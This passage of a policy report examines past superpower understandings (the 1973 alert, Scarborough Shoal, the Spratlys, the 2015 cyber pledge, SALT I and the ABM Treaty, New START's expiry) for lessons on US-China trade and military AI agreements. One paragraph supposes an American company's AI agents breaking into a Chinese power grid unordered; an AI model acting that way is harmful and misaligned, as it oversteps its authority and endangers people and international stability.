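The day after the alert, Kissinger told a Chinese diplomat that Brezhnev's threat was a bluff. Years later he said that he had not seen it as one, but that whether it was a bluff made no difference because Washington could not run the risk. William Quandt, a member of Kissinger's staff, thought Brezhnev's letter was a bluff and recalled that "we wanted to teach him a lesson".

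American intelligence suspected that a Soviet ship was taking nuclear weapons to Egypt, and JTA reported that declassified CIA briefings show this suspicion triggered the alert. But Kissinger said in November 1973 that there was no confirmed evidence of such weapons in Egypt.

On the Soviet side, Israelyan called the letter an overreaction to Sadat's pleas. He said that Brezhnev had personally added the sentence about unilateral steps in order to pressure Washington, and that no one in the Politburo intended to intervene. *Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept* adds that the general staff had no plan to do so. This account probably comes from a single witness, who had worked for the government he was describing, but Brezhnev's mild response fits it well.

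*Stumbling Toward Armageddon*, an article by the historian Sergey Radchenko republished by Almendron, describes Soviet papers released later. Brezhnev was exhausted and dependent on sleeping pills. Around the time he wrote to Nixon, he also asked the Politburo to consider stationing warships off Tel Aviv or letting Egypt fire Soviet-supplied rockets deep into Israel. Someone quietly blocked these ideas. Moscow may therefore have been close to doing something dangerous even if it had no plan to send troops.

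### Was the alert needed?

Radchenko thinks the alert sobered Brezhnev, who did not want a nuclear war over an unreliable client. If so, the alert may have helped the colleagues who were already restraining him.

The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reached the opposite conclusion in *We All Lost the Cold War* (1994). They argued that the alert could not have deterred an intervention Soviet leaders did not intend, and that it might have provoked them. *Multipolar Nuclear Dynamics in the Middle East* (2008), a study released by the Pentagon, likewise calls American nuclear signalling in the crisis "useless and irrelevant".

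The Politburo debate supports the charge that the American alert was risky. The alert led Andropov to argue for mobilisation, and American officials who already suspected an invasion would have learned of a Soviet alert. Politburo members had reasons for restraint besides fear of the United States. The Soviet army was unprepared, and Brezhnev was about to address a World Congress of Peace-Loving Forces in Moscow, with more than 3,000 delegates.

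In arguing that he could not run the risk, Kissinger considered only the danger of doing too little. He could also have offered Brezhnev real pressure on Israel, which saved the Third Army two days later. An early reply promising that pressure, along with the observers, would probably have met most of Brezhnev's demand. But officials who had two hours and feared that Soviet troops were about to take off can't be expected to have known this.

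Two decisions come close to this report's definition of a miscalculation. Kissinger gave Israel extra time because he misjudged what it would do, which led to a superpower crisis. If Israelyan is right, Brezhnev threatened to act alone because he expected cooperation, but the United States responded with a nuclear alert.

### How far the case applies to trade and AI

The 1973 ceasefire failed partly because nobody recorded the positions it was supposed to freeze. The trade truce has a similar weakness, since Washington expects mineral shipments to return to "appropriate levels" that nobody has defined. Egypt and Israel resolved their dispute by negotiating a larger settlement instead of continuing to argue about the old line. Bessent and He Lifeng say they want a larger settlement too.

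Private assurances are a second danger that also applies to US-China talks. Kissinger told Brezhnev one thing and Meir another, and some of the colleagues who had to interpret Brezhnev's anger did not know he had done so. If an American official privately assured Beijing that there would be no new chip controls, other officials might be just as puzzled when China accused the United States of breaking a promise.

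The biggest difference between the 1973 ceasefire and the trade truce is that in 1973 a client state was doing the fighting. Israel had its own aims, and Washington could press it but not command it, yet Moscow judged American honesty by what the Israeli army did. In the trade truce, each government sets its own tariffs and licences, and neither has to answer for an ally's attack. Trade disputes also develop over weeks, which leaves time to ask for an explanation before retaliating.

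A serious AI incident could resemble the 1973 crisis. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might hold Washington responsible for an attack that Washington had not ordered, and officials might have only hours to respond. Washington would have more power over an American company than it had over Israel, but only if it knew which company's agents were responsible.

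## Earlier US-China understandings on Scarborough Shoal, the Spratly Islands and cyber theft

Between 2012 and 2015, American officials thought they had reached three understandings with China, on ships at a disputed reef, military construction on artificial islands and the hacking of companies. None was a treaty, and all were looser than the 1973 ceasefire, which had a published text. American officials came to believe that China had broken all three.

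### Scarborough Shoal, June 2012

Scarborough Shoal is a ring of reef around a lagoon, about 124 nautical miles from the Philippine coast. China, the Philippines and Taiwan all claim it. In early 2012 the Philippines controlled it in practice, according to a case study by AMTI, the maritime research project of CSIS. On 10 April armed sailors from a Philippine frigate boarded Chinese fishing boats there, but two Chinese government ships arrived before the sailors could make arrests. The Philippines soon replaced the frigate with a coast guard ship, but by 21 May its two vessels faced five Chinese cutters and more than a dozen trawlers.

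Fu Ying, then the Chinese vice foreign minister responsible for Asia, gives her account in *Huangyan Dao* (Fu, 2023), titled with the shoal's Chinese name. She explains that the main channel into the lagoon is too shallow for vessels over 100 tons, so China's large patrol ships stayed outside. In late May, Beijing sent smaller boats in to face the Philippine ones. A promise to withdraw "from the shoal" could therefore mean leaving the lagoon or leaving the area altogether.

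On 1 June Fu met Kurt Campbell, the US assistant secretary of state for East Asia, at a hotel in Virginia. She writes that she told him she had no authority to promise anything, but thought the Chinese boats would not need to stay in the lagoon if the Philippine boats left. Two days later Campbell called to say the Philippine boats had gone, and China began withdrawing its own. By her account, they had discussed only the boats in the lagoon, not the larger ships outside it.

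American officials, however, thought they had brokered "a deal for a mutual withdrawal", according to The National Interest's *Learning the Lessons of Scarborough Reef*. Fu recalls Campbell later telling her, "You've successfully manipulated us."

The Philippine accounts differ. *The back channels* (Tordesillas, 2012), a reconstruction based on interviews, reports that the American ambassador in Manila told Foreign Secretary Albert del Rosario that Beijing had agreed to a simultaneous withdrawal. Del Rosario ordered the Philippine vessels out in the middle of the night. *Ex-envoy Cuisia* (Marquez) reports that Jose Cuisia, then the Philippine ambassador in Washington, said the Americans had confirmed China's agreement to him too, but he gave the agreed date as 15 June. In an interview quoted by GMA News, he said the Americans had obtained the promise from the Chinese ambassador; in the other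 accounts, they obtained it from Fu.

President Benigno Aquino also had a secret negotiator, Senator Antonio Trillanes, who was meeting Fu and another Chinese official. AMTI quotes Trillanes as saying "there was never a commitment for a total pullout". He had been working on an arrangement for China to quietly remove two ships a day. Trillanes did not know about the American deal, Tordesillas reported, until Aquino asked him to find out why Chinese ships were still there. The Chinese asked for 48 hours to pass on the orders. Before they had finished withdrawing, the Philippine foreign ministry publicly accused them of breaking an agreement. Some of AMTI's sources thought this accusation led Chinese officials to call off the withdrawal to avoid looking weak at home.

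China seems to have taken its boats out of the lagoon for a while. Fu dates this to 5 June. Manila removed its last two vessels from the area on 15 June, as a typhoon approached. About two weeks later, SunStar quoted a former Philippine ambassador to Washington, apparently del Rosario, as saying that neither country still had boats "inside the shoal". Chinese government ships were reportedly still outside the lagoon.

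But China soon returned. In July the Philippine foreign ministry complained of Chinese ships inside and outside the shoal, and Chinese crews were reportedly chasing Filipino fishermen away. China has kept at least two coast guard ships permanently in the lagoon since 2012, according to Inquirer's *China bares 'special arrangement' with PH on Scarborough in 2016*. Fu defends the continued patrols by arguing that Manila still wanted to take the shoal, but keeping ships in the lagoon goes beyond the arrangement she says she discussed with Campbell.

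A spokesman for President Rodrigo Duterte later disputed del Rosario's account, saying there was "no proof" that Washington had brokered an agreement, according to the Philippine News Agency's *No US-brokered talks to end Panatag Shoal standoff*. His denial is weak evidence, because Duterte wanted good relations with Beijing and blamed del Rosario for losing the shoal. Del Rosario and Fu also had reputations to protect.

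The most likely explanation is that Fu's suggestion came to be reported as an agreement as it passed to Campbell, then to the American ambassador and then to del Rosario. The notes that Campbell and Fu made on 1 June could settle much of this. If Campbell's notes record a conditional remark about the lagoon, Washington gave the Philippines a false assurance, but if they record a firm date for all ships to leave, Fu's account is wrong. Beijing's orders to its ships would show whether it ever planned a wider withdrawal.

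Manila withdrew based on what it had been told and lost control of the shoal. This was a misperception, but not a miscalculation in the strict sense, because the withdrawal did not start a fight.

### The Spratly Islands, September 2015

By 2015 China had built artificial islands on seven reefs in the Spratlys, a chain in the South China Sea that several countries claim in whole or part. At a press conference in Washington on 25 September, President Barack Obama said he had told President Xi Jinping of his concerns about "the militarization of disputed areas". Xi then said, through an interpreter, that construction in the Nansha (Spratly) Islands did "not target or impact any country, and China does not intend to pursue militarization". The White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015) records the exchange.

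The two governments did not put Xi's statement on militarization into a joint text. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Xi Jinping and President Barack Obama of the US Jointly Meet* (2015) summarises his other remarks on the South China Sea but omits it. But Beijing was not hiding the statement, since the state news agency Xinhua put it in a headline, *China not to pursue militarization of Nansha Islands in South China Sea* (2015).

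The remark surprised many American officials, who immediately tried to build on it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit* (2015). Within a week, Assistant Secretary of State Daniel Russel said Washington would discuss with Beijing how to ensure that China was "in no way militarizing" the islands.

American officials soon treated Xi's statement of intent as a promise, and sometimes claimed it covered more than he had said. In February 2016 China stationed anti-aircraft missiles on Woody Island. Admiral Harry Harris, the American commander in the Pacific, said this could be the kind of militarisation that Xi had "said he would not do" (USNI News, 2016). But Woody Island is in the Paracels, which China has controlled since 1974, not the Spratlys. Paal (2016), in *Obama Tests China’s Xi on South China Sea*, pointed out that critics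 were confusing the two chains. In 2019, according to AFP's *China’s Xi Jinping broke promise on South China Sea*, General Joseph Dunford, the most senior American officer, said that Xi had "promised" Obama not to militarise the islands, but gave the wrong year for the statement.

In October 2015 the Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying said the islands had "a limited amount of necessary military facilities for defense purposes only", and that this was not militarisation. When a reporter pressed her, she replied, "I wonder how you understand the word 'militarize'", according to The Diplomat's *China Won't 'Militarize' the South China Sea* (2015). She said the countries really militarising the area were those holding large military drills there, meaning the United States and its partners. Beech (2016) reported that in March 2016 Fu Ying, a spokeswoman for China's legislature, asked whether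 it wasn't the United States that had deployed most of the advanced aircraft and warships in the area.

The head of the Chinese navy, Wu Shengli, went further in January 2016, saying that the amount of defences China installed "completely depends on the level of threat we face" (quoted in *Defining Militarisation*, published by RUSI, a London defence think tank). On this view, Xi's statement was conditional, and Beijing would decide when the condition had been met.

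Satellites and officials recorded what China built:

- By March 2016 the islands had two airfields that military aircraft could use, and Chinese military personnel occupied them, according to Paal.
- In December 2016 CSIS reported that satellite images appeared to show anti-aircraft and anti-missile weapons on all seven islands, as described in *Island defenses 'legitimate, legal'* (Li, 2016), a China Daily article.
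- By April 2018 China had also added deep-water piers and barracks, according to The Japan Times (2018).
- In May 2019 Dunford listed runways 3 km long, ammunition stores and the routine deployment of missile defences.
- In September 2020 the State Department accused China of deploying anti-ship cruise missiles, The Washington Times (2020) reported.
- In March 2022 the United States said that China had fully militarised at least three islands. China replied that every sovereign state had the right to "necessary national defense facilities" on its own territory, according to the Macau Daily Times.

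Beijing admits that it put military facilities on the islands, so the two governments disagree about what "militarization" means, and more photographs would not settle the dispute. The Diplomat's *Xi Jinping and Maritime Militarization* (2016) argues that Xi cannot have meant to keep soldiers off the islands, since every government occupying land in the Spratlys had stationed troops there for decades. On this view, he more likely meant that China would not be the first to prepare its forces there for a fight.

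That is a very narrow meaning to give a remark made minutes after Obama had complained about militarisation. Listeners would naturally have thought that both presidents meant the same thing by the word. Hua did announce the Chinese definition within weeks, so Beijing did not invent it years later as an excuse. But she spoke of "limited" facilities, and it is hard to call 3 km runways with cruise missiles nearby limited.

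American actions may also have influenced what China built. In early 2016 the Philippines agreed to give American forces access to five air bases, including one on Palawan, the large Philippine island nearest the Chinese outposts. Paal described a security dilemma, in which each side sees its own moves as defensive and the other's as offensive. He expected China to present every new deployment as a response.

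Chinese military plans from before September 2015 would be the best evidence of whether Xi was honest. If they already included missile sites, he was concealing his intentions. If commanders ordered the missiles only after American patrols increased, the Chinese explanation would look stronger, but Obama would still have received a much weaker assurance than he thought.

### Cyber theft, September 2015

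Obama and Xi announced a more carefully worded pledge on cyber theft at the same press conference. Washington had been preparing sanctions over the alleged hacking of American companies, which gave Beijing a reason to agree. The two governments negotiated identical wording and published it separately, according to the Congressional Research Service. Neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking, including trade secrets and confidential business information, "with the intent of providing competitive advantage to companies or commercial sectors".

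They also agreed to respond promptly to each other's requests for help with investigations. Senior officials would meet twice a year to review the responses, and Xi mentioned a hotline, separate from the ones between the two militaries.

The pledge did not forbid hacking for national security, which the United States regards as a normal activity of governments. The United States says it does not steal secrets for its companies. By accepting the clause about intent, China appeared to accept the distinction between the two for the first time. Days earlier, in Seattle, Xi had described both commercial theft and the hacking of government networks as crimes. In his remarks beside Obama, he left out the commercial purpose and rejected "online theft of intellectual properties". Taken literally, that would cover the theft of a missile design as well as a drug formula, which neither government is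 likely to have meant.

The clause about intent was also hard to apply. Suppose Chinese hackers copy the design of an American jet engine. The pledge forbids the theft if a state-owned company uses the design to sell engines to airlines, but allows it as espionage for national security if the Chinese air force uses it. The same files could serve both purposes. Investigators who find the intruders can often see which files they copied, but not who received them in China. The word "knowingly" left another gap, because a government can deny knowing what a private contractor was doing.

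*Red Line Drawn*, a June 2016 report by the American security company FireEye, covers 262 successful break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups that FireEye suspected were based in China or served Chinese state interests. Of these break-ins, 182 were in the United States. The number of active break-ins fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016.

The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so it is not clear evidence of compliance. FireEye thought that Xi's reorganisation of the military, public exposure of Chinese hacking and American pressure had all contributed. That pressure included criminal charges against five Chinese officers in May 2014. FireEye also found that 13 of the groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after September 2015. Its count covered only intrusions it could detect, so the decline could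 partly reflect hackers becoming more careful. The count also included break-ins for any purpose, while the pledge covered only theft for commercial advantage.

In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The following month the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with working with China's Ministry of State Security to hack technology companies and firms that manage other businesses' computer systems. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the hacking violated China's commitment. The indictment also accused the hackers of stealing personal data on more than 100,000 members of the US Navy. Military personnel records are an ordinary target for intelligence agencies, so the same hackers may have broken the pledge in some intrusions but not in others.

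China's Foreign Ministry called the charges fabricated, said China had never taken part in or supported the theft of commercial secrets, and accused the United States of spying on other countries. China had admitted its construction in the Spratlys and defended it as legitimate, but it denied the alleged theft altogether, so this disagreement was about facts as well as wording.

Washington had a political reason to make the accusation in 2018, because it was fighting a trade war and had cited Chinese hacking to justify tariffs. Still, Britain and other allies blamed the same hacking group, and the indictment was detailed, though an indictment contains only allegations. Orders from the ministry to steal particular designs, or proof that it had passed them to a company, would be much stronger evidence. American agencies may have such evidence but be unwilling to publish it, because doing so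 could reveal how they obtained it.

### How the three understandings compare

| | Scarborough Shoal, 2012 | Spratly Islands, 2015 | Cyber theft, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Low: accounts differ on which ships, which waters and what date | Low: nobody defined "militarization" | Fairly high: the text names the act and its purpose |
| Written joint text | None published | None | Identical wording, published separately |
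| Observable compliance | Good: ships are visible | Good: satellites show construction | Poor: hackers hide, and their purpose is harder still to see |
| China's answer to the accusation | There was no such deal | The facilities are defensive | The theft did not happen |

The commitment on cyber theft was the most precise of the three and the hardest to check. Anyone with satellite images could watch the construction in the Spratlys, but without a definition of "militarization" they could not say when Xi's statement became false. An understanding therefore needs both a precise text and visible conduct, and none of these had both. The oral understanding on military AI of November 2026 has neither so far.

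More specific terms would not always have been possible. A written agreement naming the lagoon, the ships and a date might have prevented much of the confusion at Scarborough Shoal, but China might have refused to sign it if it was willing to leave only quietly. The agreement could have been kept secret, but then Manila could not have used it to prove a breach in public. In the Spratlys, Beijing would probably have rejected a list of forbidden weapons, since it insisted that it could defend what it considered its own territory.

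The three disputes also differ in how strongly they suggest Chinese bad faith. At Scarborough Shoal, the intermediaries may have given the impression of a promise that Beijing never made. In the Spratlys, China built openly and explained within weeks how it interpreted Xi's words, although its later deployments were hard to reconcile even with that interpretation. The cyber case looks most like deliberate cheating if the American charges are true, because the hackers acted in secret and Beijing denied everything. An American negotiator who treats all three as proven broken promises will therefore trust China less than the evidence justifies.

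## The SALT I and ABM agreements and their consultative commission

Under the agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of 1969-72 (SALT I), the United States and the Soviet Union had long written texts, satellites to count missile launchers and a permanent commission for complaints. The United States and China had much less to help them resolve disputes over the Spratly Islands or cyber theft. Yet the Americans and Soviets still quarrelled over a missile, a radar and a type of weapon that nobody had built yet.

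### What the two agreements limited

Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements on 26 May 1972. The Interim Agreement, meant to last five years, stopped both countries from building more fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). During the talks, the Soviet Union had increased its ICBMs from about 1,000 to about 1,500, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. Either country could add submarine missiles if it retired older launchers, up to a total of 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty had no end date. It limited defences against long-range ballistic missiles, because each side would probably have answered the other's defences by building more missiles. Each country could defend its capital and one missile field, with up to 100 interceptors per site. In 1974 they agreed to cut this to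 one site per country.

### The "heavy" missile

The Interim Agreement banned converting launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones, but did not define "heavy". Everyone agreed that the Soviet SS-9 was heavy and the SS-11 was light. The Americans worried about missiles in between, because a bigger missile can carry more warheads. By the late 1970s, American debates often assumed that the Soviet Union could soon destroy about 90% of American ICBMs by firing only 210 of its own, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008).

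American negotiators wanted to count any missile larger than the SS-11, roughly 70 cubic metres, as heavy, but the Soviets refused. The two sides agreed only that the dimensions of missile silos would not be "significantly increased", which they took to mean an increase of more than 10-15%. On the day of the signing, the US delegation added a unilateral statement, which gives one party's interpretation of an agreement without the other's acceptance. In it, the delegation regretted the lack of a definition of a heavy missile and said the United States would consider any ICBM "significantly greater" in volume than the largest existing light one to be heavy. The statement is in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972).

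In April 1973 the Soviet Union began testing the SS-19, which was well above the American limit. It then deployed the missile in modified SS-11 silos.

Deploying the SS-19 was lawful because the Soviet Union had rejected the only definition of "heavy" that covered it, and the only agreed numerical limit applied to the silo. Sidney Graybeal, who had worked on SALT I, explained this to senators at a secret hearing in 1979, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee later published as *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). He said the silo limit kept the SS-9 out of SS-11 silos, but "no one should have dreamed" that it solved the problem of the SS-19.

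Even the silo limit was loose, because the 1972 text did not settle whether the 15% applied to a silo's diameter alone or to its depth as well. Volume depends on depth and the square of the diameter, so making a silo 15% wider increases its volume by 32% (1.15² is 1.32), and making it 15% deeper as well brings the increase to 52%. In 1979 the negotiators of the next treaty, SALT II, limited the increase in volume to 32% however the builder achieved it (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*).

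The American delegation knew that a unilateral statement did not bind the other side, because it had just rejected a Soviet one. On 17 May 1972 the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, declared that if America's NATO allies built more missile submarines, the Soviet Union could build more too. The Americans rejected the statement a week later. Semenov repeated it on 26 May, and they rejected it again.

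Washington still saw the SS-19 as bad faith, partly because of what the Nixon administration had said at home. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), prepared that May to explain the agreement, claimed "a freeze specifically on heavy missiles (SS-9s)". Members of Congress who heard such claims could easily think that the Soviets had promised not to build anything like the SS-19. Graybeal recalled being asked on Capitol Hill whether the missile violated the agreement "as presented to Congress", even if it was not a technical violation.

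Critics also thought the Soviets had planned the gap. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argued that the Soviets left terms undefined to protect weapons they were developing. Graybeal agreed that they had refused the definition because they knew how big the SS-19 would be. But it is more honest to refuse a ban than to sign one and break it. A Soviet adviser had also told an American adviser during the talks that a larger missile was coming, so the negotiators had some warning. The misperception was mainly among people who had heard only the administration's account.

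Another unilateral American statement helped the Soviets. The ABM Treaty banned testing air-defence radars "in an ABM mode", meaning against long-range missiles. The statement listed what the Americans would count as such a test, but exempted radars used for range safety or for measurements at test sites. When Washington later complained about tests involving the radar of the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile, Soviet officials said they were using the radar for those purposes and mentioned the American statement.

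Unilateral statements work better when a government announces its own plans. Senator Jacob Javits suggested that Washington announce it would keep sharing nuclear information with its European allies under SALT II. If Moscow then ratified the treaty without objecting, it could hardly claim later to be surprised.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

Early-warning radars detect incoming missiles, but a large one deep inside a country can also help guide interceptors. The parties to the ABM Treaty therefore agreed in Article VI to build new early-warning radars only along their borders, facing outward (text reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*).

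In 1983 American satellites photographed a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It was about 800 km from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. In August the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983) cited the photographs as evidence of a violation and criticized President Ronald Reagan's administration for keeping quiet. The administration itself accused the Soviet Union of a violation in 1984.

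Moscow replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which was a clever defence because the treaty allowed such radars. A statement attached to the treaty limited phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, to a "potential" of three million. Potential is the average power in watts multiplied by the antenna's area in square metres, so a radar with 30 kilowatts of average power and a 100-square-metre antenna would be at the limit. But radars for tracking objects in outer space were exempt, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972).

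Satellites could show where the radar was and which way it faced, but not what its operators would use it for. American officials also struggled to tell missile-defence radars from early-warning ones. They told their delegation to one of the treaty's regular reviews that the physical features visible from space gave "only ambiguous conclusions". The instructions are in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*.

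Some Americans doubted the charge. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1986) argued that the Soviets had exploited loopholes but might not have technically violated the treaties, and that the radar was not militarily significant. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar, according to Britannica's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*. Heritage had been right about the breach, but the article may also have been right that the radar mattered little militarily, since one unfinished radar is far from a national missile defence.

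The Soviet government had cheated, but it could not hide a building that size, so it lied about the building's purpose. A clause that exempts something based on its purpose allows this kind of lie. If the treaty had banned every large radar in the interior, whatever it was for, the photographs alone would have proved a violation.

### Weapons based on "other physical principles"

In 1983 Reagan began the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defences, including lasers in space. In Article V of the ABM Treaty, both countries had promised not to "develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems based in space, at sea, in the air or on mobile launchers. But in October 1985 the administration announced a "broad interpretation" under which it could develop and test space-based systems that used new technology. The Christian Science Monitor printed the disputed clauses in *ABM Treaty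 excerpts*.

The administration relied on Article II, which describes an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. It read this wording as limiting the treaty to 1972 technology. It also relied on Agreed Statement D, in which the parties promised that if systems based on "other physical principles" appeared, limits on them would be "subject to discussion" and agreement. The administration's supporters argued that the parties would not have needed to discuss limits on lasers in space if the treaty already banned them.

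The traditional interpretation starts from the same article, which defines an ABM system as "a system to counter strategic ballistic missiles". That definition would include a laser, and the word "currently" suggests that the list of parts was an example and could change. On this reading, Article V already banned space-based lasers, and Agreed Statement D dealt with fixed lasers on land. The parties had allowed each other some fixed land-based defences, so they needed a rule to stop either of them from adding lasers to those sites before they agreed on limits.

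The traditional interpretation is more convincing because it gives both "currently" and Agreed Statement D a purpose. The broad interpretation would also have made the ban on space-based systems nearly worthless, since a government could have avoided it by using a newer weapon. Washington later repudiated the broad interpretation, which *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia article, calls "ill-conceived". Before that, the administration was accusing Moscow of breaking the treaty at Krasnoyarsk while claiming unusual freedom under it for its own programme, so Soviet officials had little reason to believe that Washington cared about the text for its own sake.

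An AI agreement could have this problem within months of signing. Suppose two governments agreed to notify each other of every AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and to discuss any later methods. If a company then built an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power, its government could say it owed no notification until the two sides agreed on a new rule. The other government could say the promise had always covered models that capable. Defining the models by what they can do would reduce this risk but make the promise harder to check. The negotiators could also specify which rules apply while they discuss a new method. The 1972 negotiators promised to discuss new weapons but left room to argue over what each side could do in the meantime.

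### How the Standing Consultative Commission worked

The two governments created the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) in December 1972 to deal with questions about both agreements and an earlier one on preventing accidental nuclear war. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* (Federation of American Scientists, 1972), it met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either side could call an extra session.

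Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and as many advisers as it wanted. Graybeal, who had spent 14 years at the CIA, was the American commissioner from 1973 to 1976, with an air force general as his deputy. The Soviet commissioner was General G. I. Ustinov and his deputy was Victor Karpov, according to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976).

An American complaint went through several steps:

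1. Intelligence agencies noticed something that might break an agreement.
2. Officials from the State and Defense departments, the CIA, the arms control agency and the White House compared it with the text. They also considered whether raising it would reveal how the United States had found out.
3. The president decided whether to raise it, as a White House paper in the Ford Presidential Library explains.
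4. The American commissioner usually told his Soviet counterpart what was coming, then presented the question in Geneva.
5. The Soviet commissioner sent it to Moscow, apparently as high as the Politburo, and came back with an answer.
6. The two sides discussed the answer in full meetings, small groups or messages between sessions. If they reached an agreement, they could record it in English and Russian.

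This could be slow. The SS-19 first flew in April 1973, but the Americans did not raise it until early 1975. Intelligence analysts needed time to work out its volume, and officials disagreed about what to do.

Under rule 8 of the Federation of American Scientists' *Standing Consultative Commission Regulations*, the commission met in private and could publish its proceedings only if both commissioners agreed. Graybeal thought this let the two sides clear up ambiguous cases before outsiders concluded that the agreements were collapsing. His successor, Robert Buchheim, told the senators that the word "cheating" came up in meetings. He said the Soviets would tolerate almost any language in private, but not "out in the street". Privacy also protected intelligence sources. Graybeal did not want the Soviets to learn how much the United States could see, because he thought their uncertainty about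 this deterred them from cheating.

The commission's privacy made the agreements harder to defend in public. Six congressional committees received the commission's understandings, but ordinary Americans heard only that it had resolved the complaints. Senator Edmund Muskie pointed out that people were more likely to believe a specific accusation than a general denial.

### What the commission settled

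The commission's most useful work was settling practical details. The Interim Agreement required the Soviet Union to dismantle old launchers as it added new submarine missiles, but did not define dismantling. In 1974 the commission agreed on detailed procedures and a deadline of four months from the start of a new submarine's sea trials. The procedures were meant to ensure that restoring an old launcher would take at least as long as building a new one.

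In 1975 American intelligence expected the Soviets to report that they were six launchers over the level at which dismantling was required. The Soviets reported being 23 over, and the Americans later confirmed the figure.

The following year the Soviets missed the deadline for dismantling about 41 launchers, but admitted it before the Americans complained. They agreed not to start sea trials of more replacement submarines until they had caught up. The newspaper columnist Jack Anderson later accused them of falsely claiming in June 1976 that they had finished. They were certainly still behind that October. They should have dismantled 67 launchers by then, but had fully dismantled at least 39 and nearly finished another 20, according to the CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction*. Graybeal called the missed deadline the only clear violation that he knew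 of. A CIA official at the hearing said there was no evidence that the Soviets had ever had more usable launchers than they were allowed.

| Question | Who raised it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Possible testing of the SA-5 radar against long-range missiles | United States | The Soviets stopped the activity |
| Size of the SS-19 | United States | The commission left it to the SALT II negotiators, who counted the SS-19 as light |
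| Late dismantling of old launchers | Soviet Union, before Washington could | The Soviets admitted it and eventually caught up |
| 177 disused American launchers | Soviet Union | SALT II exempted them |

Some of the disused launchers were silos that now belonged to farmers. Graybeal thought the Soviets had brought up the launchers mainly to keep the number of complaints even between the two sides. The only Soviet complaint he considered legitimate was that the shelters the Americans had put over their Minuteman missile silos could block the view from satellites.

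### Critics and defenders

The American government claimed that whenever it had raised a concern, the Soviets had either stopped the activity or provided information that removed the concern. Buchheim told the senators something similar. But the SS-19 was an exception, because the Soviets kept deploying it and Washington eventually accepted it. Buchheim and Graybeal had also served on the commission they were assessing.

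Critics thought the commission had made violations look acceptable. Former defence secretary Melvin Laird wrote that the Soviets had repeatedly and "contemptuously" broken their treaties, though Graybeal thought Laird had stretched the facts. A paper in the CIA's files, *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, cited Soviet camouflage and "negotiating deception" as reasons to doubt Moscow's good faith. Senator John Glenn worried that a president who had campaigned hard for SALT II would not want to report violations soon after it took effect. Graybeal replied that a president who cared about the treaty would raise problems early, before suspicion undermined it.

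The record supports the commission's defenders on technical questions. The commission worked well when both governments wanted to keep an agreement and needed to decide how to carry it out. But it had no judge, and it could not force either side to answer because each provided information voluntarily. It could not supply the definition of a "heavy" missile that the negotiators had failed to agree on. It didn't settle the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar while Moscow was lying about it, or stop Washington from reinterpreting the ABM Treaty.

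Graybeal also advised against making the solution to one complaint depend on another. Washington and Beijing linked their complaints in 2025, when the US lifted curbs on chip software in exchange for faster rare-earth licences from China. Such a bargain can restore trade quickly, but it doesn't settle whether either side had broken its promise.

### US-Russian consultation since New START expired

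The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002. New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and it had its own private commission for compliance questions.

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty but promised to respect its limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Russia also stopped the data exchanges the treaty required, as Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reported. New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century.

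President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did too, but Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. American and Russian officials met in Abu Dhabi that week and agreed to restore a high-level military dialogue, suspended since 2021. The Kremlin said they had also agreed to start arms talks quickly. But its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, dismissed a reported plan to observe the old limits informally for six months and said any extension would have to be formal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

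Six months later, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue on the subject. In late September, Peskov said talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

China has refused to join, and Russia wants any wider treaty to cover Britain and France. Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war. The restored military dialogue lets American and Russian officers talk, but the two countries no longer have agreed limits on their forces or inspections to check compliance.

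## Incident agreements and hotlines between rival militaries

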